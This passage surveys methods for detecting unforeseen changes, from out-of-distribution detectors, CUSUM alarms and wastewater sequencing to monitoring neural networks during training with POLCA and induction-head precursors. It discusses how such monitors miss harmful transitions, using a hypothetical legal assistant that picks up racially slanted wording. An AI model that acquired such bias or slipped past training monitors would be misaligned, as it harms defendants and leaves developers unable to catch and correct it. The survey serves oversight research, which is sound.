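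An obvious response is to train the classifier with an extra class for "anything else". Li's team tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes. They used cups and skyscrapers as training examples for the extra class. The classifier recognized bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as belonging to the extra class, but it did badly on hamsters and mice.

The value of labelled outliers varies widely. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) compared a classifier that had seen labelled outliers with detectors that had not, over 19 settings involving images, text and scanned documents. When a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles was given photographs of house numbers, the labels added nothing, and both approaches had an AUROC of 0.999. In most of the settings where outliers resembled normal inputs, labels raised the AUROC by between 0.02 and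 0.10. The largest difference was for newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, where the classifier reached 0.88 and the best detector 0.60. Balachandran retracted an initial finding that labels help more the closer the outliers are to normal inputs, because the original measure of closeness was itself a detector's score and the trend vanished under an independent measure.

### Guessing the description

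Someone who cannot describe the target may still be able to guess at it. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested how much such guesses help. They collected 655 photographs that ImageNet's compilers had mislabeled and that belong in none of its 1,000 categories. One shows a Denison barb, a fish, labeled as an electric ray.

They used eight vision-language models, which measure how well an image matches a phrase. A detector can give such a model the 1,000 known names along with a list of other names, and flag images that match the other names too well. Rozumnyi's team varied only the list. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of normal images, the average results were:

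| Other names given to the detector | Share of outliers missed |
|---|---|
| None | 77.8% |
| 5,000 dictionary words unlike the known categories | 74.6% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the known categories, proposed by a language model | 58.6% |
| The correct names of the outliers | 13.8% |

The models could therefore represent most of the differences, but the detectors had not been given the words for them. The language model proposed names without seeing any outliers, and its guesses produced 30% of the improvement that the correct names did. Guesses close to the known categories helped far more than general vocabulary, which suggests that a broad description can help even when nobody has foreseen the particular target. Even with these guesses, the detectors missed more than half of the outliers.

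### When unfamiliar images looked more probable

By 2019, researchers had found that generative models, which seemed to offer a way around the limits of a classifier's features, could fail badly at detecting novel inputs. A generative model learns to produce data like its training data. Many can also assign each input a likelihood, which is its probability density under the model, so a detector can flag inputs with low likelihoods. But Glow, a generative model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to its own training images.

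Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the models, but *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed an explanation that applies even to a perfect model. If random images are made of 3,072 numbers, each drawn independently from a bell curve centred on mid-grey, the image with the highest density is plain grey. Yet the process would practically never produce it, because 3,072 small deviations add up. Nearly every image lies about √3072, or 55, standard deviations from plain grey, in a thin shell called the typical set. A plain grey image is therefore abnormal even though it has a higher density than any normal image.

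Their repair flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. For a batch of M images, the test flags the batch if

| (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H | > ε,

where p is the model's density, H is the average of −log p over the training images, and resampling from other normal images sets the threshold ε. With the model that had failed on house numbers, the test flagged 42% of batches of two and every batch of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of normal batches.

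The repair had limits. When the outliers came from a similar collection of photographs with 100 other categories, the test flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images in each. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on celebrity faces, photographs of animals and vehicles had almost the same likelihoods as faces. Their average likelihood was closer to the training average than that of new faces, so no threshold could separate the two groups.

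Novelty is even harder to detect in single images. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, tested a different model on house numbers. Flagging low likelihoods gave an AUROC of 0.16, much worse than guessing, while flagging both very low and very high likelihoods gave 0.69. On celebrity faces, however, flagging both lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.77. A simple bell-curve model of the pixels failed on house numbers in the same way, so the problem is not limited to deep networks.

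Someone also has to choose which property of an input should be typical, because statistical theory does not determine this. Li and colleagues point out that the plain grey image is highly atypical in its distance from the centre but typical in its average brightness.

### Why benchmark scores are often high

Detectors do very well on many standard benchmarks. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on a strong image classifier. The best AUROC was 0.998 for photographs of plants and between 0.96 and 0.97 on three collections that researchers had checked for mislabelled images. On the team's own collection it was 0.842, and at a 5% false positive rate the best detector missed 65% of the outliers, compared with 1.2% of the plants. The detectors could find the plants without a description of them because the plants were far from anything the classifier had learned. The third claim is therefore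 false if it means that nobody can detect an undescribed target.

Prior knowledge partly explains other high scores. The classifier had trained on a larger collection, ImageNet-21k, before learning the 1,000 categories, and ImageNet-OOD takes its outliers from that larger collection. The network was therefore already familiar with the outliers, even though they fell outside the 1,000 categories. Li's team saw AUROC jump on ImageNet-OOD for networks with this kind of training, even when their accuracy on normal images hardly changed. Broad training is a sensible way to prepare for unknown objects, but such a result is little evidence that a network can detect targets unlike anything in its training data.

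Reporting the best of 21 detectors for each collection also uses the answers, because in practice someone would have to choose a detector before knowing them. The choice may matter less for images, where variants of the Mahalanobis distance often perform best. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated lunar lander and found that the best detector depended on the anomaly. One did best on a stuck actuator and another on altered physics.

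Some benchmarks are easy to do well on without recognising what the images show. Wang and colleagues found that a simple test of correlations between pixels could separate images of house numbers from images of animals and vehicles with an AUROC of 0.95. Tuning a detector on known outliers can also give misleading results. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) trained classifiers to separate normal images from one collection of outliers. The classifiers were nearly perfect on that collection but averaged 68% accuracy on a different one, where guessing would give 50%.

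### Unfamiliar changes and harmful ones

All these experiments test whether a detector recognises inputs that come from a different source than its training data, but none tests whether it recognises harm. An unfamiliarity score would find dangerous changes in a network only if they were more unfamiliar than harmless ones. That is doubtful during training, because most of what a network learns is new to it. Suppose 600 of 1,000 transitions give a network a new ability, including all 20 dangerous ones. A perfect novelty detector would flag all 600, but only 20 of those would be dangerous, a precision of 3.3%, which is hardly better than the base rate of 2%.

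A detector can also fail because its reference set contains examples of what it should flag. Balachandran found a document benchmark in which the detector had to flag memos as unfamiliar even though its reference set contained memos. The detector's AUROC rose from 0.326 to 0.911 after Balachandran removed the memos from both the network's training data and the reference set, and retrained the network. The same failure could occur if the legal assistant acquired its slanted wording gradually. If the earlier checkpoints in the reference set already contained some of the slant, more of it would look normal. Balachandran could remove the memos because they were already a named class, but developers looking for an unnamed danger wouldn't know what to remove.

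The problem with dogs and cats probably applies here too, since the assistant's slanted wording may use nearly the same features as its ordinary legal style. But developers have two advantages over the image researchers. They can compare two checkpoints on thousands of inputs at once, and the typical-set test improved greatly when it pooled as few as ten images. They can also use features from more than one layer.

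Developers who have trained similar models before could also use those earlier runs as the reference set. Far fewer harmless transitions would then stand out. Learning to rank precedents, for example, would be familiar because every previous legal model had learned it at about the same stage. But this would help only with dangers that the earlier models lacked. If they had all learned from the same sentencing opinions, the slanted wording would be familiar too.

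## Change-point detection and alarm systems in service

Checkpoints arrive in order, so a monitor can add up weak evidence over many readings, whereas an image detector evaluates each photograph separately. Change-point detection is the task of noticing as quickly as possible that a stream of readings has changed. It began in factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, and engineers, network operators and epidemiologists now run such alarms every day.

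### Adding up small pieces of evidence

The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. The designer supplies the density of readings before the change, f₀, and after it, f₁. Each new reading x gets a score Z = log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), which is positive if the reading fits the changed state better. The running total is

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Zₙ),

and the alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold. Without the reset at zero, a long quiet period would build up a large negative total that later evidence would have to cancel. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, derive the reset from the fact that nobody knows when the change happened. W is the total score since whichever starting point makes the strongest case for a change.

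Suppose the readings follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the designer expects the mean to rise from 0 to 1. The score for each reading x is then x − 0.5, and the scores are added to a running total that is reset to zero whenever it would go negative. Readings of 0.2, −0.4, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.8 give totals of 0, 0, 0.6, 1.0 and 2.3. Before the change, the average score is −0.5, so the total keeps falling back to zero. After the change, the average is +0.5, and the total reaches a threshold of 5 in about 10 steps. Without a change, noise sets off a false alarm about once every 930 steps.

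The same detector can barely detect a fall in the mean. If the mean drops to −1, the average score is −1.5, and the alarm takes more than three million steps on average, far longer than it takes when nothing has changed. The detector is also slow to detect small rises. A rise to 0.25 takes about 140 steps to detect, while a CUSUM designed for that rise, with equally rare false alarms, would need about 80.

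### The price of not knowing what will change

In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden worked out how fast any detector can be. Suppose false alarms must be at least γ steps apart on average. Take the average delay in detecting a change, assuming the worst possible timing and the worst possible readings beforehand. For large γ, Lorden showed that no detector can bring this delay much below

log γ / I,

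where I is the average score per reading after the change, and that CUSUM comes close to this limit. In 1986 Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion.

Because the delay grows only logarithmically, false alarms can be made much rarer without adding much delay. In the example I is 0.5, so making them a thousand times rarer adds only about 14 steps. The logarithm also limits the extra delay from not knowing where a change will appear. Someone watching 1,000 measurements, any one of which might rise by 1, can run a separate CUSUM on each. Raising every threshold by log 1,000, or 6.9, keeps the original guarantee on false alarms and increases the average delay from about 10 steps to about 24. Janssen's limit on how thinly power can spread applies to a fixed amount of data. When a change persists and readings keep coming, a designer can compensate for not knowing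 where it will appear by accepting a longer delay. As before, this works only if the change is concentrated in one of the measurements.

In this theory, a false alarm is one that sounds before anything has changed, so detecting a real but harmless change counts as a success. Raising the threshold makes alarms from noise exponentially rarer, but it only delays the alarm for a harmless change that lasts. The quantity I measures how different the new readings are from the old ones, so the detector catches large changes sooner than small ones, whatever their consequences.

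Designers who don't know the size of the change can use a generalised likelihood ratio. This method tries every size above a chosen minimum and keeps the one that fits the recent readings best. Lorden proved that it too approaches the shortest possible delay as false alarms become very rare. The cost is a weaker guarantee. For CUSUM with threshold h, the chance that noise ever carries a test started at a given moment over the threshold is at most e^(−h). For the generalised version, Lorden's bound is

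e^(−h) × (1 + h/I₁),

where I₁ is the value of I for the smallest change the designer cares about. With h = 5 and a smallest shift of 0.5, the factor in brackets is 41. Restoring the original guarantee would mean raising h to about 9.3, which nearly doubles the delay for a shift of 1. Bartroff and Tartakovsky call this bound "usually overly pessimistic", so the real cost is probably lower. With a smallest shift of 0.1 the factor is 1,001, so the designer still has to decide how small a change is worth catching.

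Another approach is to design a detector for the hardest case in a range of possible changes. According to *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009), such a detector should perform worse than a CUSUM designed for the correct distributions. *Quickest Change Detection with Post-Change Density Estimation* (2023) is about estimating the new distribution from the readings, which requires some readings from after the change. Nonparametric methods often rank each reading against a sample of normal ones, so the false alarm rate doesn't depend on how the normal readings are distributed. A chart that adds up these ranks will catch a rise in the typical reading, but it will mostly miss a doubling of the spread around the same middle value.

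These methods need no description of harm, but they all depend on a normal state that stays stable long enough to measure.

### Detecting a fault and naming it

Control engineers, who design the automatic systems that run aircraft and chemical plants, distinguish three tasks. Detection means establishing that something is wrong, isolation means finding the faulty part, and identification means estimating the fault's size and behavior over time. They usually start with a model of the healthy machine and track residuals, the differences between the model's predictions and the measurements. A residual that moves away from zero, perhaps far enough to trigger a CUSUM alarm, indicates a fault.

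Suppose a pump fills a water tank that drains through a valve, and sensors measure the inflow, the outflow and the water level. An engineer can run three checks. The balance check compares the change in level with inflow minus outflow. The pump check compares the measured inflow with the flow expected at the pump's speed. The valve check compares the measured outflow with the flow expected from the valve's opening and the water level.

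| Fault | Balance check | Pump check | Valve check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow sensor reads high | Moves | Moves | Steady |
| Outflow sensor reads high | Moves | Steady | Moves |
| Leak in the tank | Moves | Steady | Steady |
| Worn pump | Steady | Moves | Steady |

The engineer needs only the model of the healthy tank to detect a fault, but needs the table to isolate it, and the table takes a separate calculation of how each fault would show. If the balance check shows that the tank is losing two litres a minute more than the sensors account for, the engineer can also identify the size of the leak.

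A fault missing from the table can look like one that is in it. If rain gets into the tank, only the balance check moves, and an operator relying on the table would look for a leak. Recording the direction of the movement would fix this, but only an engineer who had thought of rain would know why the direction mattered. Lorden's statistical test, described by Bartroff and Tartakovsky, has the same limitation. It chooses among N possible sources of a stream of readings and stops when one source scores higher than every other by a set margin. Someone must supply a probability density for each source beforehand, and the test can only choose one of those N sources.

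The third claim, that we must have a standard of danger before detection, therefore fits isolation better than detection. Even for isolation, the description can be written after a fault first occurs. An operator who opens the lid and finds rainwater can add a row to the table for next time. The second claim still holds, because the table doesn't record how much a fault matters. A leak of water and a leak of chlorine can produce the same residuals.

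### Unusual traffic and attacks

Network operators have looked for intruders with signature detectors, which search traffic for patterns from known attacks, and with anomaly detectors, which flag departures from normal traffic. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why operators rarely used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, despite years of academic work on them.

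One of their answers is the "semantic gap" between reporting that traffic is unusual and telling an operator what it means. A new program or a misconfigured server can produce traffic as unusual as an attack does. The right response also depends on local policy. Identical file-sharing traffic may be acceptable at a university and forbidden at a company. Likewise, the legal assistant and the historians' model could show the same change, but it might be acceptable in only one of them.

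Sommer and Paxson gave other reasons that apply to training runs. Ordinary network traffic varies so much that a stable picture of normal is hard to form. Errors are a serious problem, because attacks are rare and an analyst has to investigate every alarm. They also argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding things unlike them.

They advised narrowing the task by choosing a particular kind of attack and working out how it differs from legitimate activity, which amounts to describing more of the danger in advance. They also thought machine learning could help explore which features of the traffic matter, so that people could build an ordinary detector around them. The tools have improved a great deal since 2010, but an organisation still has to decide what it permits.

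### Watching for growth instead of a named pathogen

In disease surveillance, exponential growth is a better danger sign than unfamiliarity. Public health laboratories usually test sewage for particular pathogens. In *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021), the Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium proposed that laboratories instead sequence the genetic material in wastewater and rivers indiscriminately, then look for any sequence that is becoming exponentially more common. To do this without a list of organisms, analysts count short fragments, typically 30 to 40 genetic letters long. The fragments of a spreading virus should increase together, so analysts can join them up to identify what is growing. The consortium argued that relying on a list would be a weakness, because a sophisticated attacker would build a weapon without the sequences that existing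 tests look for.

The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Computational threat detection* argues that a pathogen has to become abundant in its target population to be a serious threat, so sustained growth should reveal many kinds of pathogen with few assumptions about their biology. Growth is still a prior description, since people chose it in advance for its connection with danger, but it is broad enough to cover viruses nobody has seen. It doesn't prove danger, because common colds also spread exponentially for a while.

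*Computational Approaches to Pathogen Detection* (Kaufman, 2023) compares growth with three other things a system could flag: sequences known to be dangerous, sequences that someone appears to have modified, and anything new. The last is closest to ordinary novelty detection, and it would flag far too much at present because basic tools often fail to classify half of the sequences in a sewage sample. Rare harmless organisms may also keep appearing for the first time as laboratories sequence more material, but unlike a pandemic virus, they needn't become steadily more common afterwards.

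The main difficulty is sensitivity. Suppose a laboratory finds one fragment of a virus in the first week and the number doubles every week. The weekly counts are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, so the total passes 100 only in the seventh week. The first few counts could easily be due to chance.

Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, estimated what it would cost to collect enough sequences. They combined sequencing data from earlier wastewater studies with local infection figures. When 1% of people caught the COVID-19 virus in a week, its share of the sequences ranged from about one in 4 million to one in 2.6 billion, depending on the study. They counted a virus as detected once 100 of its sequences had accumulated, and they calculated the yearly cost of reaching that point before a given share of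 the population had caught it. They also considered enrichment, in which a laboratory uses a kit to fish out the genetic material of about 40 listed respiratory viruses before sequencing. For a virus like the one that causes COVID-19, the estimates for one site were:

| Source of data | No list, 1% infected | No list, 0.01% infected | Enriched with a list, 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First California study | $271,000 | $7.87 million | $287,000 |
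| Second California study | $144,000 | $1.98 million | $69,100 |
| Ohio study | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion | No enriched samples |

Including the virus on the list therefore cuts the cost of early detection by a factor of 27 in one California study and 29 in the other. These are rare direct estimates of how much a description helps outside the laboratory. The list does not reliably help with viruses that aren't on it. For one norovirus strain that the kit did not cover, enrichment cut the strain's estimated share of sequences fivefold in one study and raised it 25-fold in the other. The estimated costs of untargeted detection may also be too low for an unknown virus, because 100 sequences are of little use until somebody notices that they belong together.

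Untargeted sequencing now runs on a large scale. Justen, Rushford and colleagues (2026) released data from CASPER, a network covering 27 sites and 13 million people, in *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States*. The network sequenced 1,206 samples between December 2023 and December 2025, at about a billion pairs of sequences per sample. According to SecureBio (2026), the biosecurity organisation that absorbed the Nucleic Acid Observatory, the network has detected measles 21 times. The first detection came from a single case in a catchment of more than a million people. In March 2026 the team took seven days to go from sample to notification, its fastest time so far. Nobody yet knows how many measles cases the network missed.

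Measles was already on the list, so these successes don't show that watching for growth works. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes two ways of detecting threats in the data: automated alerts for known pathogens and a search for signs of genetic engineering. The search flags sequences that match a known virus in one part and something else in another. It correctly flagged an engineered cytomegalovirus, but the virus was harmless and came from vaccine development at one of the sites.

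People find this out by following up. In one case the team had only a junction, 13 letters from the COVID-19 virus attached to 13 from an artificial construct. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Evaluating Outward Assembly on a Surprising Junction* describes how software searched 22 billion pairs of sequences for any that overlapped the junction, joined them on and repeated the search with the longer piece. The investigators eventually traced the artificial part to a known laboratory plasmid, a small ring of DNA. By early 2026 the growing number of flags threatened to overwhelm SecureBio's reviewers, so the team gave frontier AI models the flagged sequences, a search tool and a rubric for judging them. The models now handle the clear-cut cases, which has cut the human workload by about 80%. The rubric and the reviewers' judgement determine what counts as dangerous, and both are applied after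 a sequence has been flagged.

Kaufman's team paused its work on growth detection in 2023 until it had a long enough series of samples. Popov, Panova and colleagues have since tested the idea on stored data. *Evaluating Reference-Independent Pipelines for the Detection of Spreading Organisms in Metagenomic Datasets* compared four methods that look for spreading organisms by contrasting one set of samples with another, much as Blanchard and colleagues' theorem would suggest. The most reliable method recovered the whole genome of the COVID-19 virus from pandemic samples without a reference list, but it needed 20 days of processor time for 2 billion sequences, roughly one CASPER sample. Counting short fragments was ten times faster but missed viruses at very low concentrations. A method using a language model flagged far too much.

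A virus must spread through a population for weeks before it can cause a pandemic, but neural networks have no obvious equivalent of this growth. The legal assistant's slanted wording could form in one small transition and affect every sentencing opinion from then on.

### Warning signs before a tipping point

A different kind of alarm is meant to go off before the change happens. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, an effect called critical slowing down. Suppose a fraction φ of any disturbance remains after each step, and each step adds independent noise with variance 1. The system's variance is then 1/(1 − φ²), and its autocorrelation, the correlation between successive readings, is φ. As recovery slows and φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance rises from 1.3 to 5.3. An observer can measure the variance and autocorrelation without knowing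 what drives the system or what state it is heading for.

The review *Tipping points and cascading transitions* (2026) describes rising variance and autocorrelation as universal signatures of many complex systems. Their generality has attracted researchers in ecology, climate science and medicine, and more recently some who study neural networks.

The signs can mislead in both directions. A system near a tipping point may return to its original state, as *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (2019) points out, so even a correct reading doesn't guarantee a transition. Other shifts give no such warning, as when someone poisons a lake overnight. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) notes important exceptions to the rule that sudden shifts come from a gradual loss of stability that slows recovery. *An Early Warning System for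 Flood Detection Using Critical Slowing Down* (2020) warns that real data can produce both false alarms and misses.

It is hard to say how often this happens, partly because researchers have lacked an agreed standard for what counts as a warning. *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts* (2012) found no established reference levels for these indicators, so it treated a value outside the central 95% of an indicator's own history as a possible warning.

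The signs also take time to measure. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023) calculated how much data is needed to give a warning about a major system of ocean currents. With a 50-year window, a rise in variance becomes detectable only after the system has moved some way towards its tipping point. At that stage, detecting the rise in autocorrelation would take about 75 years of data. Closer to the tipping point, random fluctuations would on average push the system past it in less time than the window covers.

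Even a correct warning of a transition does not show whether the next state is worse. Researchers have observed critical slowing down before epileptic seizures. *Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic* (2025) applied the same two measures, variance and autocorrelation, to people falling asleep. Doctors know which of these transitions to prevent from what they already know about seizures and sleep.

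### What training runs lack

Factories and aircraft spend most of their time in a normal state that engineers can measure, but a network in training has no such state because it is supposed to keep changing. The CUSUM in the example will raise an alarm after any lasting rise in the mean above 0.5. If ordinary learning pushes a measurement up by 0.001 per step, the mean passes that level after 500 steps, and the alarm will follow even though nothing sudden or harmful has happened.

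Developers can learn what is usual from earlier training runs. They can train a small model many times with different random starting points, but repeating this with the largest models costs too much, and each new one tends to differ from the last in size, data or training method.

The shortage of known failures is harder to fix. Developers have no collection of dangerous transitions comparable to the past faults that engineers can study or the past outbreaks that epidemiologists have on record. *Wastewater Surveillance as an Event Detection System* set out to score an exponential growth model against outbreaks in the clinical records of 281 US counties. Those records are imperfect, but they let researchers set a threshold and count the outbreaks it would have missed.

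Unlike epidemiologists, who must investigate while an outbreak spreads, developers can pause training and return to the last checkpoint before an alarm. They can then repeat the training that led to the alarm with more frequent checkpoints, or with some of the data removed, to see whether the same change occurs.

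## Experiments that watch networks during training

Researchers can train a small network dozens of times and save as many checkpoints as they like. They have used such networks to test several ways of watching for transitions. Some methods test for one named skill, while others use no description of what the network is about to learn.

### Dividing training into stages

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, measured the learning coefficient λ throughout the training of a language model and divided the run into stages according to how λ was changing. To find out what had formed in each stage, they looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal components at the same points. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists the results. The model first learned common pairs of words, then longer patterns, some with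 gaps in them. In the third stage it began to form previous-token heads, components that give each position in a text information about the word before it. In the fourth it began to form induction heads, which complete the induction circuit. The loss changed only slightly when the previous-token heads began to form, so they would have been hard to detect from the loss curve alone. The method also identified a fifth stage, but the researchers did not determine the main change in it.

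λ could mark the stages without anyone naming these skills first. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post about the work, calls the approach "model- and data-agnostic". Interpreting the stages, however, required people who already knew about induction heads. An unfamiliar danger might well look like the fifth stage, which has a clear boundary but no explanation. The evidence is also largely retrospective, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Researchers have matched changes in λ to known events after training, but nobody has yet used λ to predict a transition.

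### Finding transitions that the loss curve hides

A loss curve averages the loss over many examples, and each example's loss depends on how the network's weights move in many directions at once. Sudden improvements at different times can therefore add up to a smooth curve. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation), a method for separating these improvements.

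A network's weights define a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training moves that point. POLCA first chooses directions in this space. At regular checkpoints, it finds those in which the loss curves most sharply, keeping each new direction at right angles to those it already has. It then drops any direction along which movement raised the average loss over the whole run, because such directions mostly reflect weights swinging back and forth.

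Next, it estimates how much of the change in each example's loss came from movement along each direction. If θₜ stands for the weights at checkpoint t, the main part of the estimate for example x and direction b is

⟨b, ∇L(x; θₜ)⟩ × ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩.

The first factor is the slope of the example's loss along b, and the second is the distance the weights moved along b. A smaller term corrects for curvature. Suppose an example's loss has a slope of −2 along one direction and +1 along another, and the weights move 0.10 along the first and 0.15 along the second. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.20 and the second raises it by 0.15, so the example's loss falls by only 0.05 overall, which nearly hides what the network learned along the first direction.

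Adding up these contributions over time gives a curve for every example in every direction. For each direction, a clustering algorithm then groups the examples whose curves move together and leaves out those that fit no group. The assumption is that examples that improve together along the same direction depend on the same skill. Someone then has to read the examples to identify the skill.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a small network learning to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves revealed which digit of the answer the network was working on, but not whether it had to carry a 1. None of these clusters contained more than about 51% carries, while POLCA's best cluster contained 97%. About 36% of POLCA's clusters, but none of the ordinary ones, had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off.

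The researchers knew about carrying and used it to score the clusters, but POLCA contained no description of it. This partly supports the view that a detector can find a skill first and people can recognise it afterwards. However, the score came from the best cluster, and picking out that cluster required knowing about carrying. Someone who had never heard of carrying would have had to notice it by reading all the clusters.

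The second network had 40 million weights and learned English from Wikipedia. The team started with 30 directions and dropped four. Software labelled each cluster by the parts of speech of the word being predicted and the three words before it. In 22 of the remaining 26 directions, at least one cluster had a simple label, meaning one or two parts of speech accounted for 70% of its examples. The researchers refined these labels by hand after looking at the most common words and the ten examples nearest the centre of each cluster. In one cluster, the network was predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital".

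For the legal assistant, POLCA might group the sentencing opinions whose losses fell when the model learned the slanted wording. The automatic label could only describe grammar, perhaps "adjective after a verb". A person would still have to notice that the adjectives varied with the defendant's race, which would be hard if the ten central examples all concerned defendants of the same race.

The researchers say the main problems in applying POLCA to larger models are its need for frequent checkpoints and compute-intensive curvature calculations. They also warn that one direction may mix several concepts. POLCA uses the whole run to decide which directions to drop, so it would need changes before it could raise an alarm partway through.

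### Inputs that nobody thought to include

Like the spectral heat capacity, POLCA can reveal only changes that affect the inputs in its monitoring set. λ has the same limit because it depends on the data used to calculate the loss.

Quantum chemists have a similar problem. They approximate the behaviour of electrons with a limited set of mathematical functions, and if they choose the set badly, they can entirely miss a chemical bond breaking. They have developed ways of choosing these functions, partly because they know which kinds of bond they are studying, but developers trying to detect an unspecified danger know less about what they are looking for.

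Published experiments rarely test what happens when the monitoring set lacks inputs that a transition affects. Hennick and Corlouer, for example, tested their spectral heat capacity on transitions already known from other researchers' work, which they could reproduce and date for themselves. The data in such a setting is simple, so a monitoring set is very likely to include affected inputs.

### Forecasting one named skill

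A warning signal that rises before a known transition may still be of little use if it also rises when no transition is coming. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) criticizes earlier work, including Hennick and Corlouer's, for not reporting how much warning a signal gave at a controlled rate of false alarms. To measure this, Howe trained networks that would acquire a skill and others that could not.

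Howe trained 30 two-layer networks on the same artificial language with the same settings, changing only the random seed, and used a known precursor of induction as a signal that the skill was coming. An induction head finds what followed the current word last time by looking for the position whose previous word matches it, so it needs a previous-token head. The alarm went off when the score of the strongest previous-token head in the first layer passed a fixed threshold. Induction counted as present once the network was clearly better at predicting repeated text in two successive tests.

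The networks acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before that, or about 15% of the time it took to acquire the skill. Networks with earlier alarms also tended to acquire induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would mean exactly the same order.

A high correlation alone doesn't show that an alarm gives early warning. Howe also tried an alarm based on the training loss, with its threshold chosen in hindsight to perform as well as possible. It had the same correlation of 0.977, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it was detecting the transition as it happened. Early improvements in the network's copying were no better as a warning, because their timing had almost no correlation with that of the transition.

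Howe then tested the forecasting rule, without changing it, on networks with different settings. With a wider network and less repetition in the text, all 10 transitions fell within the predicted 300-step window. With a new artificial language, nine of 10 did. But the length of the 975-step warning depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, made it 2.27 times as long, and halving the number of examples per update had a similar effect.

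A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, the precursor appeared after a median of 84% of the time needed to acquire induction. An alarm at step 5,000 would therefore predict induction at around step 5,950, with a range of 5,550 to 6,800. Howe fixed the rule's range before testing it at another learning rate, where all five transitions fell within it. Nobody yet knows why the proportion is so stable or whether it holds for other skills.

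The precursor also appeared before induction in models that Howe did not train: public checkpoints from three families of language models. These checkpoints can't show whether the alarm predicts differences between individual runs, though, because developers usually publish only one run per configuration.

### When the precursor had another use

To measure false alarms, Howe trained fifteen networks that could not acquire induction. Ten were trained on text without repetition, where induction doesn't help, and five had only one layer, which is too few for the circuit. None of the fifteen set off the alarm. Howe had expected the first ten to form the precursor anyway, but they didn't, because it wasn't useful on that text either.

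Howe then built a language in which the next word depended partly on the word before the current one, so previous-token heads were useful for a reason other than induction. In this language, the precursor appeared in all 10 networks that Howe had prevented from learning induction, so all 10 alarms were false.

The fix was to raise an alarm only when the circuit signal and an early behavioural sign of copying appeared at the same test. Neither was reliable alone, since the behavioural sign also gave brief false alarms in two of 10 runs. Together they gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked networks. In networks that did learn induction, they ranked the transition times perfectly and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. With only 10 blocked networks, a detector that gives false alarms in 26% of such networks would still have about a 5% chance of giving none.

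A known circuit is the fullest kind of prior description, yet relying on one failed completely when the same component served another purpose. Likewise, if developers of the legal assistant watched for components that track a defendant's race, they might get an alarm when the model learned discrimination law, which it needs to know. Howe solved the problem by adding a test for the behaviour itself, which is still more prior description.

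Howe claims the results only for one skill in small models. The networks trained for the experiment had one or two layers, and the public models had at most about a billion weights. Most capabilities that worry developers have no known precursor, and a laboratory training one very large model has no copies with the capability blocked to use for measuring false alarms. Howe suggests making such copies by removing the training data that the capability needs or by altering the network so that the capability can't form.

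### Warnings without a named skill

Howe's experiments also included signals that did not rely on a named circuit, taken from 466 training runs in which small networks showed grokking. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, learns to answer new ones. Howe had altered some of the runs, changing the time of grokking by a factor of up to about 100.

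One spectral measure, which used no labels, appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning. Spectral measures, such as the spectral heat capacity, summarise a matrix by its eigenvalues or similar quantities. Howe then ran a pre-registered confirmation, fixing the test and the standard for failure before the new data existed. The measure failed, raising false alarms in new runs where grokking could not happen. Closer inspection showed that it had largely detected Howe's own interventions.

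If an intervention changes both the network's internal structure and when grokking occurs, a signal that only detects the intervention will seem to predict grokking. Developers could make a similar mistake in safety research when they compare a model given harmful training with one that had none. A detector might respond to differences in the length or style of the training data and appear to have found the harm.

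Howe trained a forecaster to combine several measurements, and on ordinary runs it gave warnings a median of 10,400 steps in advance. It stopped giving useful warnings on runs with altered training, because the interventions changed the measurements that kept its false alarms low. A simpler signal still worked on those runs but was more prone to false alarms when blocked networks resembled successful ones. Developers often change their training methods, so they would need to retest a tuned alarm each time.

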